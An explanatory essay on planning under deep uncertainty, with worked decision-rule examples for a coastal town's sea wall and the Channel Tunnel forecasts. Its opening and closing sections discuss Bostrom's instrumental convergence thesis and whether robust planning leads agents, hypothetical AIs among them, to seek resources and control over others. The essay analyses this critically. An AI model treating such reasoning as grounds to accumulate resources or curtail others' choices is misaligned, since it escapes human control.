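# Planning under deep uncertainty: robust and adaptive strategies, and whether they lead agents to seek power

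## What deep uncertainty is, and what counts as seeking power

Planning under deep uncertainty is a branch of decision analysis for choices whose consequences extend further into the future than anyone can forecast, such as how high to build a sea wall, which weapons to buy for a war twenty years off, or how fast to cut emissions. Analysts in this field test candidate plans against many possible futures, look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, and prepare in advance to change it. The usual approach in policy analysis is instead to make a best estimate of the future and pick the plan that does best under it. Much of the early work came out of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that began in defence planning, and water, climate, transport and energy planners have since adopted the approach.

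Plans made for deep uncertainty often include reserves, spare capacity and options deliberately left open. Philosophers who write about artificial intelligence have argued, from a different starting point, that almost any capable agent has reason to acquire such things, whatever its final goals. If both the planners and the philosophers are right, it may be hard to distinguish planning prudently under uncertainty from seeking power.

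### From risk to deep uncertainty

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, gave the standard definition. Uncertainty is deep, on their account, when at least one of these things is unknown to the analysts or in dispute among the people who have to decide:

- the model that describes how the parts of the system affect one another
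- the probabilities to attach to the model's key variables
- the value to place on the possible outcomes

In their open-access handbook, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) repeat this definition and add that deep uncertainty can also arise from the actions people take over time as events surprise them.

The definition of deep uncertainty covers disagreement about values as well as unknown probabilities. Two ministries that agree on the probability of every flood still face deep uncertainty if they disagree about how to weigh a ruined village against a closed port, and further research on floods will not resolve it. Deep uncertainty can also exist when no one feels unsure, as when two experts are each confident in conflicting models.

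The economist Frank Knight drew the underlying distinction in 1921, when he separated risk, where one can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where one cannot. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which people need not follow the standard axioms of probability, and economists still use his word, "ambiguity", for much of what planners call deep uncertainty. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim used the term "severe uncertainty". Lempert and colleagues took the word "deep" from a 2001 talk in which the economist Kenneth Arrow described the position of climate policymakers, but they wrote their own definition.

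Marchau and colleagues divide uncertainty into levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At one level the odds are roughly known, as when choosing a queue in a supermarket. At another there are a few possible futures with no probabilities attached, and a sensible response is like leaving an umbrella in the boot of the car. Uncertainty becomes deep when there are very many plausible futures, or when planners know only that they do not know.

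Some analysts object that a person can always express uncertainty as a subjective probability, however shaky. This Bayesian view underlies most formal decision analysis. The disagreement is sharpest over climate scenarios. One side holds that nobody can derive reliable probabilities for future emissions. The other replies that if experts decline to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. Calling a problem deeply uncertain is therefore partly a judgement about how far to trust probabilities that one could always make up.

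### The Channel Tunnel forecasts

Marchau and colleagues use the rail tunnel between England and France, which opened in 1994, to illustrate the danger of ignoring uncertainty. Their figure of about 21 million passengers in 2017 covers all the tunnel's services. The clearest record is for one of these, Eurostar, the train that links London with Paris and Brussels.

Forecasters produced at least a dozen estimates of Eurostar's traffic before it ran. *Review of HS1 Demand Forecasts* (2012), which HS2 Ltd commissioned to find out what had gone wrong as it planned Britain's next high-speed line, compares them with the results. The forecasters expected between 11 and 17 million passengers in the first year. Eurostar carried 2.9 million in 1995, its first full year, and 4.9 million in 1996. They also expected 21 to 27 million by 2010, but after fifteen years of service the trains carried 9.5 million,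 so a slow start might explain only part of the error.

The forecasters had left out or misjudged several things. Ferry companies cut their fares and promoted duty-free shopping. European governments deregulated aviation, and low-cost airlines drew British travellers away to Spain, Portugal and central Europe. The forecasters had also assumed that the train would draw people from far beyond the capitals, but in 1996 only 3% of passengers were travelling outside France or Belgium, and 12% were going to or from the parts of England beyond the South East. Early studies assumed that every foot passenger on the ferries would switch to the train, but later surveys found that over a quarter of them were day-trippers, probably travelling for the duty-free shopping.

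Above all, the market did not grow. In 1997–98, when Eurostar was already running, the consultancy Booz & Company built a model that assumed growth of about 80% by 2010 in nearly every segment. Visits between Britain and its four nearest continental neighbours instead fell from 25.8 million in 1997 to 23.8 million in 2010.

*The Channel Tunnel* (Anguera, 2006), an economic evaluation of the whole project, found a similar pattern. Forecasters had accurately predicted the tunnel's share of cross-Channel traffic but badly overestimated the size of the market. The tunnel won its share in a fare war with the ferries, which cut its revenue. Construction costs also doubled, for unrelated reasons. Anguera concluded that the British economy would have been better off if the tunnel had never been built.

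The dozen forecasts that pointed the same way were weaker evidence than they probably seemed, because many of the forecasters had adjusted earlier studies and carried over their weaknesses for years. The range of forecasts was also misleading. The actual number of passengers in 2010 fell outside it by more than ten million. Even an accurate forecast is weaker evidence than it appears, since errors can offset each other. Booz & Company's forecast of 2004–05 came within 2% of the outcome, mainly because it overestimated market growth again and was too cautious about other things.

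The case shows how a single forecast can mislead, but not that a robust method would have done better, because nobody tried one. The reviewers, who were partly judging Booz & Company's own work, thought it hard to see how anyone could have foreseen the stagnant market, and planners will not list a scenario that nobody imagines. Still, planners can test what happens if a market does not grow at all by running the model once more, without having to predict that outcome.

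### Optimised, robust and adaptive plans

Suppose the railway companies of 1990 had to decide how many trains to order and how much to borrow. An optimised plan fits the order to the best forecast, say 15 million passengers in the first year. It is the most profitable plan if the forecast is right and possibly ruinous if it is wrong. A robust plan is meant to be acceptable across a range of outcomes, so the companies would choose an order they could survive at 3 million passengers and would not regret too much at 17 million. Under an adaptive plan, they would order a small fleet now, pay for the right to buy more trains at a fixed price, and write down in advance the passenger count at which they will use that right.

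Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and under the different values of the parties to the decision. Such a strategy may not be the best one in any future. It can also fail. Lempert and colleagues ended their demonstration, on sustainable development, by describing the few futures their preferred strategy could not handle, so that decision makers could see the risk they were taking. A robust plan need not be adaptive (keeping an umbrella in the car, for example), but they found that robust strategies often are, and that the best response to deep uncertainty is often both well hedged and able to change.

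Several methods put these ideas to work:

- **Robust decision making**, RAND's method, in which analysts run plans through hundreds to millions of simulated futures, look for the conditions under which each plan fails, and revise the plans.
- **Info-gap theory**, Ben-Haim's method, which measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan stops meeting a set requirement.
- **Minimax regret**, a rule that compares each plan with the best available option in every future and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.
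- **Adaptive pathways**, a method developed largely by Dutch water researchers, in which planners map sequences of measures and the conditions under which each measure will no longer do.

All of these methods take time and money. Marchau and colleagues judge that they tend to be worth it when the uncertainty is deep, the planner has many options, and the system is complex enough to surprise experts. With few options or well-understood odds, the ordinary forecast-based method does nearly as well.

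Assumption-Based Planning, an older RAND technique that James Dewar and his colleagues developed in 1993, makes a distinction that matters for the question of power. It separates hedging actions, which reduce the damage if a bad future arrives, from shaping actions, which are meant to influence which future arrives. Keeping spare trains is a hedging action, while lobbying the government to keep low-cost airlines off the Paris route would be a shaping action.

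### Three things called power

"Power" can mean the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. It can also mean a stock of resources, such as money, land, energy or spare capacity. A third meaning is control over other agents, either by deciding what they can do or by stopping them from deciding.

People who have options, resources or authority over others often have all three, so the word "power" is easily used for any of them, but it is possible to have one without the others. The right to buy trains later widens a company's options and adds almost nothing to its resources. An aviation regulator can ground a fleet without owning an aircraft. The tunnel's owners held a huge, unique asset, but heavy losses left them with fewer options than a company that had built nothing.

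Long-term planning involves some control over others, even when nobody intends it. Lempert and colleagues say the purpose of long-term policy analysis is to choose present actions that shape the options of future generations. If a government floods a river valley, future generations have fewer options than if it leaves the valley undeveloped, but either way it decides for people who have no say.

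Nick Bostrom made the philosophical argument for expecting capable agents to gather the means to achieve their goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper on the motives of hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. He argued that several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The things he discusses are survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He lists "backup systems or perimeter defenses" among the uses of extra resources, and these closely resemble a planner's redundancy and hedges.

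Bostrom also limits the claim. An agent without easy ways to acquire resources may find that getting more is not worth the effort. Rivals of similar strength may already hold the available resources, and he admits that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet understands. Even where the thesis holds, it does not make an agent's particular actions easy to predict.

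Instrumental convergence and robustness both concern what is useful across a wide range of cases, but the ranges differ. A robust strategy in Lempert's sense has to be acceptable under the values of all the parties at the same time, whereas a convergent means is useful to whichever agent holds it and may come at everyone else's expense. For example, a water reserve that a whole river basin agrees to share meets Lempert's standard, but one that a city seizes from its neighbours may be useful only to that city.

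### The argument in three steps

The suspicion that robust planners are power-seekers in disguise rests on a chain of claims:

1. An agent that cannot forecast will use robust rules to choose its plans.
2. Robust rules favour plans with hedges, redundancy and broad capacity.
3. To acquire and hold such things is to seek power.

Each claim can fail while the others stand.

An agent that cannot forecast has alternatives to robust rules. It can make up subjective probabilities and maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted sum of the values of the outcomes. It can ignore the uncertainty, which Marchau and colleagues concede is attractive to a politician with a tight budget. Or it can recognise a familiar type of situation and repeat the response that worked before, as experienced fire chiefs do when they reach a burning building.

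Robust rules may also favour less capacity. In the Channel Tunnel case, the danger was too few passengers, and a plan that held up across futures would probably have been smaller, with less debt. Hedges also cost money, so a rule that penalises cost may reject them.

In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it cannot be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking and gathers more resources to go on checking, as long as nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility. The agent keeps acquiring resources because it is uncertain and maximises expected utility. An agent that needed only a good enough chance of having made 32 paperclips would stop. Robust decision rules could likewise lead an agent to stop or to keep acquiring resources, depending on whether it wants enough robustness or as much as it can get.

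Whether hedges amount to power depends on what power means. If it means having options, hedges provide power almost by definition, but this is fairly harmless, as when someone keeps an umbrella in the car. If it means having resources, spare reservoirs and cash reserves count, but a plan that is flexible only because it will be reviewed in five years does not. Hedges give control over other agents only under further conditions, for instance when the resources are scarce and others want them, or when the other agents are among the uncertainties the planner wants to remove. Shaping actions are the most likely to lead to this kind of control, since the surest way to make a rival predictable is to take away its choices.

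Even if this argument fails at any of these points, capable agents might still seek power. Bostrom's reasoning doesn't depend on deep uncertainty. An agent with an excellent forecast might still want more resources because it can see exactly what it would do with them.

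## How the main decision rules rank the same three plans

Decision theorists have proposed half a dozen rules for choosing a plan when there are no agreed probabilities. These rules give different rankings even for a problem with three plans and three possible futures, which is small enough to work by hand and shows what each rule favors.

Suppose a coastal town must choose its sea defences now, and the sea may rise by a low, middle or high amount over the century. Most forecasters expect the middle amount. Plan A is a wall built for that forecast. Plan B is a much larger wall, built at once. Plan C is a small wall on foundations wide enough to carry a taller one later. The payoffs are invented and represent the damage avoided minus the cost of building, so higher is better.

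| Plan | Low rise | Middle rise | High rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, built for the forecast | 80 | 100 | 10 |
| B, built large now | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| C, built small with room to extend | 85 | 80 | 45 |

A does very well if the forecasters are right, but a high sea overtops it. B never does very well, because the town pays for the whole wall in every future. C does worse in the high future, where the extension comes late and costs more. C's payoffs also depend on how soon the town learns which future it faces, which a table with one column per future leaves out.

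In the formulas below, u(d, s) is the payoff of plan d in future s, and p(s) is the probability of that future.

### Averaging over the futures

The formula for expected utility, the standard rule, is:

EU(d) = sum over s of p(s) × u(d, s)

With probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the low, middle and high futures, A scores 16 + 70 + 1 = 87. B scores 59 and C scores 77.5, so the town builds A.

This result depends heavily on the high future's probability of 0.1. If the low future stays at 0.2 and probability moves from the middle future to the high one, C overtakes A once the high future reaches about 0.27, and B overtakes C at about 0.51. An expected-utility maximiser will therefore buy flexibility or bulk if a high sea is likely enough, so neither choice is peculiar to robust rules.

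If nobody can supply odds, planners can treat all the futures as equally likely, a rule associated with Laplace and called the principle of insufficient reason. The average payoffs are then 63.3 for A, 60 for B and 70 for C, so the town builds C. But the result depends on how the planners list the futures. If they split the high future into three versions with the same payoffs, there are five futures, and the averages become 42 for A, 64 for B and 60 for C. The town now builds B, even though the planners have no new information about the sea.

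### Worst cases and degrees of optimism

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin in the 1940s. It ignores probabilities and compares the plans by their worst payoffs:

choose the d with the largest value of min over s of u(d, s)

The worst payoffs are 10 for A, 50 for B and 45 for C, so under maximin the town builds B. The margin is only 5 points, and it depends on what an unused wall costs. If B's payoff were 6 points lower in every future, its worst payoff would be 44 and the town would build C. Maximin leads to a big wall only when having too little protection is worse than having overspent.

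Maximin can be extremely cautious. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) imagines a stranger who leaves four envelopes and lets the householder open one. One envelope holds either 201 or 202 Australian dollars. Another may hold as little as 2 dollars or as much as 500 million, with several other large sums possible. Maximin picks the first because it guarantees at least 201 dollars. In *Info-Gap Decision Theory*, a chapter in the handbook edited by Marchau and colleagues, Ben-Haim (2019) relays a second complaint, that worst cases are usually rare and therefore poorly understood, so it is odd to base the whole decision on the event one knows least about.

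The economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule softens the pessimism by mixing each plan's best and worst payoffs. The planner picks a weight a between 0 and 1 for the best case:

H(d) = a × (best payoff of d) + (1 − a) × (worst payoff of d)

A scores 10 + 90a, B scores 50 + 20a and C scores 45 + 40a. B leads while a is below 0.25, C leads from 0.25 to 0.7, and A leads above that. Any of the three plans can therefore rank first, depending on a, which describes the planner's temperament rather than the sea. The rule also ignores every payoff between a plan's best and worst. C's payoff in the middle future, which most forecasters expect, could fall from 80 to 46 without changing its score.

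### Regret, and why it depends on the menu

Leonard Savage, another statistician, introduced minimax regret in 1951. A plan's regret in a given future is:

regret(d, s) = (highest payoff any plan gives in s) − u(d, s)

The best payoffs in the three futures are 85, 100 and 70.

| Plan | Regret, low | Regret, middle | Regret, high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
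| C | 0 | 20 | 25 | 25 |

C has the smallest maximum regret of the three plans, so the town builds C. Unlike maximin, this rule counts an unused wall as a loss in its own right, because in the low and middle futures the town could have had 85 or 100 by building a smaller wall.

Suppose a consultant adds plan D, which moves the whole town inland. It pays 0 in the low and middle futures and 110 in the high one. The best payoff in the high future rises from 70 to 110, so C's regret there grows from 25 to 65 and B's from 0 to 40. A and D both have a largest regret of 100. B's largest regret is still 40, which is now the smallest, so the town switches from C to B. Adding D reversed the ranking of B and C, even though their payoffs stayed the same and nobody chooses D.

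Expected utility, maximin and Hurwicz's rule score each plan on its own payoffs alone, so a new plan may rank first but cannot change the order of the existing ones. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has more influence under minimax regret than under the other rules. For example, a contractor who wanted the big wall could get it chosen under minimax regret by proposing a relocation that nobody would approve.

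Lempert and colleagues, who measure robustness by regret in RAND's method, defend this measure by arguing that decision makers want choices that will not look foolish later compared with the available alternatives. If relocation really was possible, a town that built C and then faced a high sea did miss out on more than if relocation had been impossible. This defence works for a list of serious options but is weaker when the list is partly arbitrary, as it is for most long-term plans, because one can always divide a policy into variants or think of another.

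### Settling for enough

Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s for people who lack the time or knowledge to find the best option. The town could set a floor c and accept any plan that meets it:

accept d if u(d, s) ≥ c for every s

With a floor of 45, B and C pass and A fails. The rule doesn't rank B against C, so the town needs another way to choose between them.

In Simon's version of satisficing, the chooser examines options one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough. A town considering plans A, B and C in that order would reject A, build B and never examine C. The philosopher Michael Slote used the same word for the claim that it is permissible to choose a good enough option even when a better one is available and no harder to get. Simon's version saves the effort of searching, but Slote's claim needs a separate defence because in his cases the better option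 has already been found.

### Info-gap: how wrong can the forecast be?

Info-gap theory also starts from a requirement, but it measures how far reality can depart from the best estimate before a plan fails to meet that requirement. Ben-Haim builds the analysis from a model of the system, a requirement, and a family of sets of possibilities around the best estimate. The size of each set is given by the horizon of uncertainty, h. At h = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones.

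For the town, the estimate is the odds of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Let h be the most probability that might have to move from the middle future to the high one, so h can be at most 0.7. The robustness of a plan at requirement c is then:

robustness(d, c) = the largest h such that EU(d) ≥ c for every shift up to h

After a shift of h, the expected payoff is 87 − 90h for A, 77.5 − 35h for C, and 59 + 10h for B, the only plan that gains from a higher sea. If the town requires an expected payoff of at least 70, A meets the requirement for shifts up to 17/90, or 0.19, and C for shifts up to 7.5/35, or 0.21. B is ruled out because its expected payoff is only 59 on the original estimate. The town builds C because it tolerates a slightly larger shift than A.

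The ranking depends on the required payoff. The lines for A and C cross at about 71.5, and above that A is more robust than C. At a required payoff of 75, A can withstand a probability shift of 0.13, compared with 0.07 for C. Between 53 and 59, B is the most robust because it meets the requirement however much the probabilities shift, while C eventually fails.

Ben-Haim draws two general lessons from such curves. First, robustness falls as the requirement rises, so a planner can tolerate larger errors by requiring less. Second, a plan has no robustness when the requirement equals the outcome its forecast predicts. A town that requires the full 87 from plan A, for example, can tolerate no shift.

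His chapter gives an engineering example of the same reversal, a small electric switch that must move by at least some minimum distance. The best estimate is that a new design will move 6 units and the established one 3, but the engineers know much less about the new one. The two robustness curves cross at a required movement of about 2.4 units. Engineers who need more than that should take the new design, even though it is more uncertain, because the old one leaves little or no margin. Engineers who need less should keep the old one.

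The theory also defines opportuneness, the smallest error in the estimate that would make a windfall possible. If the town wants an expected payoff of 90, plan A could reach it with a shift of only 0.03 in probability from the high future to the middle one. Plan C could not reach it even if the high future had no chance, because its expected payoff would rise only to 81. Using the same table, a planner seeking a windfall would therefore choose A, while a planner guarding against bad surprises, with a requirement of 70, chose C.

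### The dispute over info-gap

Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, mainly objects that the theory is an old rule under a new name and that it does not deal with severe uncertainty at all.

Sniedovich supports the first objection with a proof that can be described as a game. The town names a plan and a value of h, and nature then picks the worst shift up to h. If the plan still meets the requirement, the town scores h. Otherwise it scores zero. When the requirement is 70, the town gets the highest guaranteed score by naming plan C and h = 0.21, which is the info-gap answer. Choosing the highest guaranteed score is maximin, so Sniedovich concludes that info-gap is an instance of Wald's model with an unusual payoff.

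Ben-Haim (2010) argues that maximin and info-gap are different rules because they can lead to different choices. Suppose the town thinks the shift might be as large as 0.3. The worst expected payoffs are then 60 for A, 59 for B and 67 for C, so a maximin planner builds C. If the law requires an expected payoff of 75, no plan can guarantee it, and an info-gap planner builds A, which delivers 75 over the widest range of shifts. If the town has no idea how large the shift might be, it cannot use maximin, but it can still use info-gap, which needs only the required payoff.

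Ben-Haim concedes that one can always describe an info-gap chooser as a maximin chooser with a suitable belief about how bad things could get, but he adds that real decision makers are not free to adjust their beliefs to get the right answer. That is a fair point about his own translation, but Sniedovich's proof needs no such belief. It redefines the payoff as the size of the error the town can survive, instead of the town's welfare. Sniedovich is therefore right about the mathematics, though planners who apply maximin directly to welfare will sometimes choose a different plan from info-gap planners, as Ben-Haim says. In the example, the info-gap planner accepts a possible 60 when 67 was available, in return for a better chance of meeting a legal standard. Whether that is wise depends on how much the standard matters.

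The theory contains no probabilities for the shifts, so the word "chance" there needs justification. Ben-Haim cites "proxy theorems", which show that under particular conditions the more robust plan is also the more likely to succeed. These conditions hold for the town. At a requirement of 70, every shift that makes C fail also makes A fail, so C is at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever the true probabilities. With several uncertain quantities, each plan may survive errors that make the other fail, and then the more robust plan might be less likely to succeed.

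The second objection is more serious. If uncertainty is severe, the best estimate is probably badly wrong, yet the analysis searches outwards from that estimate and stops at the first failure. Sniedovich proves that enlarging the full range of possibilities does not change the result, as long as the range already extends a little past the point of failure. Plan C scores 0.21 whether the largest possible shift is 0.25 or 0.7.

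He illustrates the problem with the example of an investor who splits money between two securities and needs a return of 10. If the investor estimates their values at 16 and 14, the info-gap choice is to put three-fifths of the money in the first. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the choice is an even split, with almost twice the robustness. Someone who has no idea of the values has no reason to prefer either starting point. The town has the same problem. At a requirement of 75, it builds A if it starts from odds of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, but C if it starts from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

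Ben-Haim answers that the analysis is not local, because the sets usually expand without limit. He accepts that changing the best guess will usually change the decision, but says the theory measures how wrong the guess can be and does not assume that it is right.

The reply does not meet the objection, because the sets can expand without limit but a plan's score is fixed at its first failure. Suppose the town requires 60. B yields 59 on the original estimate, so an info-gap planner rejects it immediately. Yet B meets the requirement for every shift from 0.1 to 0.7, while C, the winner, fails for every shift above 0.5. A planner who really distrusted the estimate would want to know that. Info-gap seems better suited to cases where the estimate deserves some trust and the question is how much. Sniedovich accepts that such cases exist but denies that they count as severe uncertainty.

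Sniedovich criticised Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory for years, and Ben-Haim attended two of his lectures in 2007. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich equated the theory's robustness measure with the "radius of stability", an established measure of how far a system can move from a given point before it fails. Sniedovich (2022) reviewed another publication on info-gap and complained that it repeated unsubstantiated claims about the theory.

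### Robust satisficing as a norm

Planners often use these measures only to organise a discussion, and some deny that their methods tell anyone what to choose. But Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, proposed robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice when the probabilities are too poorly known for maximising utility to make sense. Under this standard, one decides what outcome is good enough and then chooses the option that will produce it under the widest set of circumstances.

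In *Tough enough?* (2022), the Oxford philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether this is good advice, concentrating on RAND's version. Their case begins with a worry about the philosopher John Broome's advice to climate policymakers, which is to do their best with the probabilities and then maximise expected value. A plan that is best on one's best guess may be terrible if other probabilities are right, and Mogensen and Thorstad think it unwise to ignore those that the evidence does not rule out.

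Some writers picture the uncertain planner as a committee in which each member holds one of the sets of odds that the evidence allows. A rule for choosing under uncertainty is then a voting rule. Maximin applied to expected payoffs counts only the most pessimistic member's view of each plan, and a Hurwicz mixture counts only the most pessimistic and most optimistic views. If each member votes for a single favourite, the result is the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. If members may vote for every plan that seems good enough, the result is approval voting, which is how robust satisficing works.

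For the town, if every possible way of dividing the odds among the three futures gets equal weight, C has the highest expected payoff on about 48% of them, A on 29% and B on 23%, so C wins under the domain criterion. But if the engineers draw up two versions of C that differ in some detail, and each is slightly better on half of C's share, each version gets 24% and A wins with 29%, even though the two versions together still cover about 48%.

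Approval voting avoids this, because a member who approves of one version of C will normally approve of the other. But this works only if the standard for "good enough" doesn't depend on the other options, such as an expected payoff of at least 70. If "good enough" means "a small regret", adding or removing options can again turn a losing plan into a winning one, as plan D did. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold and reject the regret measure that is usual in RAND's work. They also argue that a fixed threshold fits catastrophes better. If nothing could have stopped a planet from becoming uninhabitable, no plan would have a large regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

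Much then depends on where the town sets the threshold. The table shows the percentage of all possible odds, again equally weighted, at which each plan's expected payoff meets that threshold.

| Threshold | A | B | C | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 100% | 98% | B |
| 70 | 43% | 0% | 55% | C |
| 80 | 22% | 0% | 13% | A |

As the threshold rises from 50 to 80, the town chooses each of the three plans in turn. The choice at 50 is hard to defend. The town builds B because C falls short of the threshold under 2% of the possible odds, and never by more than 5 points. Yet B scores 35 points lower than C if the sea rises a little and 20 points lower if it rises as expected. Robust satisficing gives no credit for scoring above the threshold, so a small gain in robustness can outweigh any surplus.

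The same paper also raises a different objection. Saying that one plan is acceptable on more of the possible odds than another requires a way to measure "more", and the obvious measure looks like a probability. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta (1972), the leading statement of the robustness idea in operations research, openly treats its criterion as equivalent to assuming that the futures are equally likely. If the planner assigns probabilities to the sets of odds, they average out to a single set of odds. For the town, equal weights give each future a probability of one-third, but under deep uncertainty the planner was supposed to have no such probabilities.

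Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the members of the committee may together describe a state of mind that is properly vague, rather than being rival guesses at one true set of odds. A measure of how many approve would then not be a probability that any of them is correct. They are not sure how many readers this will persuade, and they note that planners tend to call probabilities "unknown", which implies that there is a right answer. The reply also doesn't help when the planner counts futures instead of sets of odds, as RAND's analysts usually do, because exactly one future will happen.

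Another objection is that a satisficer may choose a plan that is worse than another in every future, provided both are good enough. Making robust satisfactoriness a necessary condition, and choosing among the plans that meet it on other grounds, easily fixes this. A harder problem is that approval voting has only been shown to be better than voting for a single favourite, and there are many other ways to vote, several of which need no threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying the norm.

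It is also too early to know whether the towns that followed the method did better, because the method is a few decades old and the decisions concern the next century or more. The long-run case for it therefore rests on intuitions about how to choose well, and the intuitions behind a fixed threshold conflict with those behind regret.

### Size or room to adapt

Part of the disagreement comes from what each rule asks the town to supply.

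| Rule | What the town supplies besides the payoffs | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Odds (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | A |
| Equal odds | A way of listing the futures | C, or B if the high future counts three times |
| Maximin | Nothing | B |
| Hurwicz | A weight on the best case | B below 0.25, C up to 0.7, A above |
| Minimax regret | A full list of rival plans | C, or B if D is listed |
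| Fixed floor | A minimum payoff (45) | B or C |
| Info-gap | An estimate and a requirement | B from 53 to 59, C up to 71.5, A up to 87 |

Which plan counts as "robust" therefore depends on the decision rule. Maximin chooses the town-size wall, which is built whether or not it is needed. Minimax regret chooses the adaptable plan, which uses less concrete and keeps the right to add more. Info-gap can justify either of them, or the plan built for the forecast if the requirement is high enough. Analysts who run computer models with thousands of futures use versions of the same measures, so they face the same disagreement.

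This weakens the second step in the argument that robust planners are really power-seekers, the claim that robust rules favour hedges, redundancy and broad capacity. The rules often do favour these, but different rules favour different ones, which correspond to different kinds of power. Plan B gives the town a stock of resources, while plan C mostly gives it options and leaves it owning less than it would under B.

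Some kinds of redundancy protect against error by reducing what an agent can do. Ben-Haim suggests that planners without numbers can judge robustness by qualities such as redundancy, flexibility and quick recovery, and applies this idea to nuclear weapons. Designers protect a weapon from accidental detonation with several independent locks, such as safety pins, secret codes, and keys held by different people. Each extra lock makes an accident less likely but also adds a way for the weapon to fail when its owner wants to use it.

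Whether a rule has a stopping point may matter more for the question of power, as it did for Bostrom's paperclip maker. A town that wants at least 45 in every future needs no more concrete once its plan meets that floor. A robust satisficer also sets a floor, but then maximises the range of circumstances in which its plan meets it. It will choose a bigger wall that holds in a few more circumstances, and keep choosing bigger ones until they cost so much that the floor itself is in danger. Ben-Haim says that how much robustness is enough is a value judgement, which the planner has to make because the calculation does not include one.

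## When keeping options open is worth its cost

A town that builds a small sea wall on wide foundations gains the right, but not the obligation, to raise it later. Economists call such a right an option. Its value depends on how much the town will learn before it has to decide whether to raise the wall. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for agents that have probabilities and maximise expected utility. Agents without a single set of probabilities value options differently, and some would pay to get rid of one.

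### Irreversible choices

Suppose a company can build a plant for 100. The plant will later yield 200 if demand is strong and 20 if it is weak, the odds are even, and the company cannot resell the plant. Building now is worth, on average:

0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 − 100 = 10

An ordinary cost-benefit test therefore favours building. But if the company can wait until it knows the demand, it will build only when demand is strong, and waiting is worth:

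0.5 × (200 − 100) + 0.5 × 0 = 50

Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than 40. The whole gain comes from avoiding a loss of 80 in the half of cases where demand is weak.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the general rule that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. If the company learns nothing by waiting, it will face the same gamble next year, still worth 10, and will have paid for the delay. The OECD likewise says this kind of option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The need to learn restricts when waiting is worthwhile under deep uncertainty, because some of that uncertainty will not be resolved in time to inform the decision.

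Most news is also inconclusive. Suppose the company can wait for a survey that is right with probability r, whether demand is strong or weak. After a good result, building is worth 180r − 80. After a bad one, it is worth 100 − 180r, which is still positive if r is below 5/9, or about 56%. A survey less reliable than that is worthless, because the company would build whatever the result. Above 56%, waiting for the survey is worth 90r − 40. If the survey is right three times in four, waiting is worth 27.5, which is 17.5 more than building now, so the company should accept a delay costing up to 17.5.

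The idea came from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed whether to develop wild land when nobody can restore it afterwards and its future value is uncertain. In a simple version with two periods, let b1 be the net gain from having developed the land in the first period and b2 the uncertain net gain in the second. Developing now is worth b1 + E(b2), where E means the average. Holding off is worth E(max(b2, 0)), because the owner can develop later if the news is good and leave the land alone if it is bad. A planner who forgets about learning values holding off at only max(E(b2), 0). The difference is the quasi-option value:

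E(max(b2, 0)) − max(E(b2), 0)

It is never negative, and for the plant it is 50 − 10 = 40.

Henry (1974) reached a similar result the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, while studying a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values choose irreversible actions more often than they should. The company would make this mistake if it treated the plant's yield as its average, 110, and built because 110 is more than 100. Henry's result holds even for planners who are indifferent to risk, so they too can have good reason to keep options open.

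People seem to respond to this incentive, at least in the laboratory. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, participants who expected more information later chose less irreversible investments, as Henry's theory predicts.

The theory does not always favour delay. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But sometimes only acting produces the information. If the company could learn the demand only by selling something, waiting would be worthless. A pilot plant that cost 15 and revealed the demand would be worth 50 − 15 = 35, compared with 10 for building the full plant at once.

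Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. The OECD's example of an irreversible cost is a fishing fleet, because the boats are hard to put to another use. A government that delays investing in a fleet keeps the option to spend the money elsewhere, but if it also delays limiting fishing, it may lose the fish for good.

The basic results also apply most cleanly to all-or-nothing projects. When a planner can choose how much to develop, the prospect of learning more does not always lead to a smaller commitment today. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a study from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that this irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, including whenever information is worth more to a more flexible planner. But it fails for people who are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. One explanation is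 that such people expect better information to make them better off later, so they feel able to use up more now.

### Larger menus and later news

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, defined what it means to value options in general. He considered a person who chooses a set of things now and will later pick one thing from it, like someone who books a restaurant now and orders next week. The person has a preference for flexibility if they always consider a menu at least as good as any shorter menu made from the same dishes.

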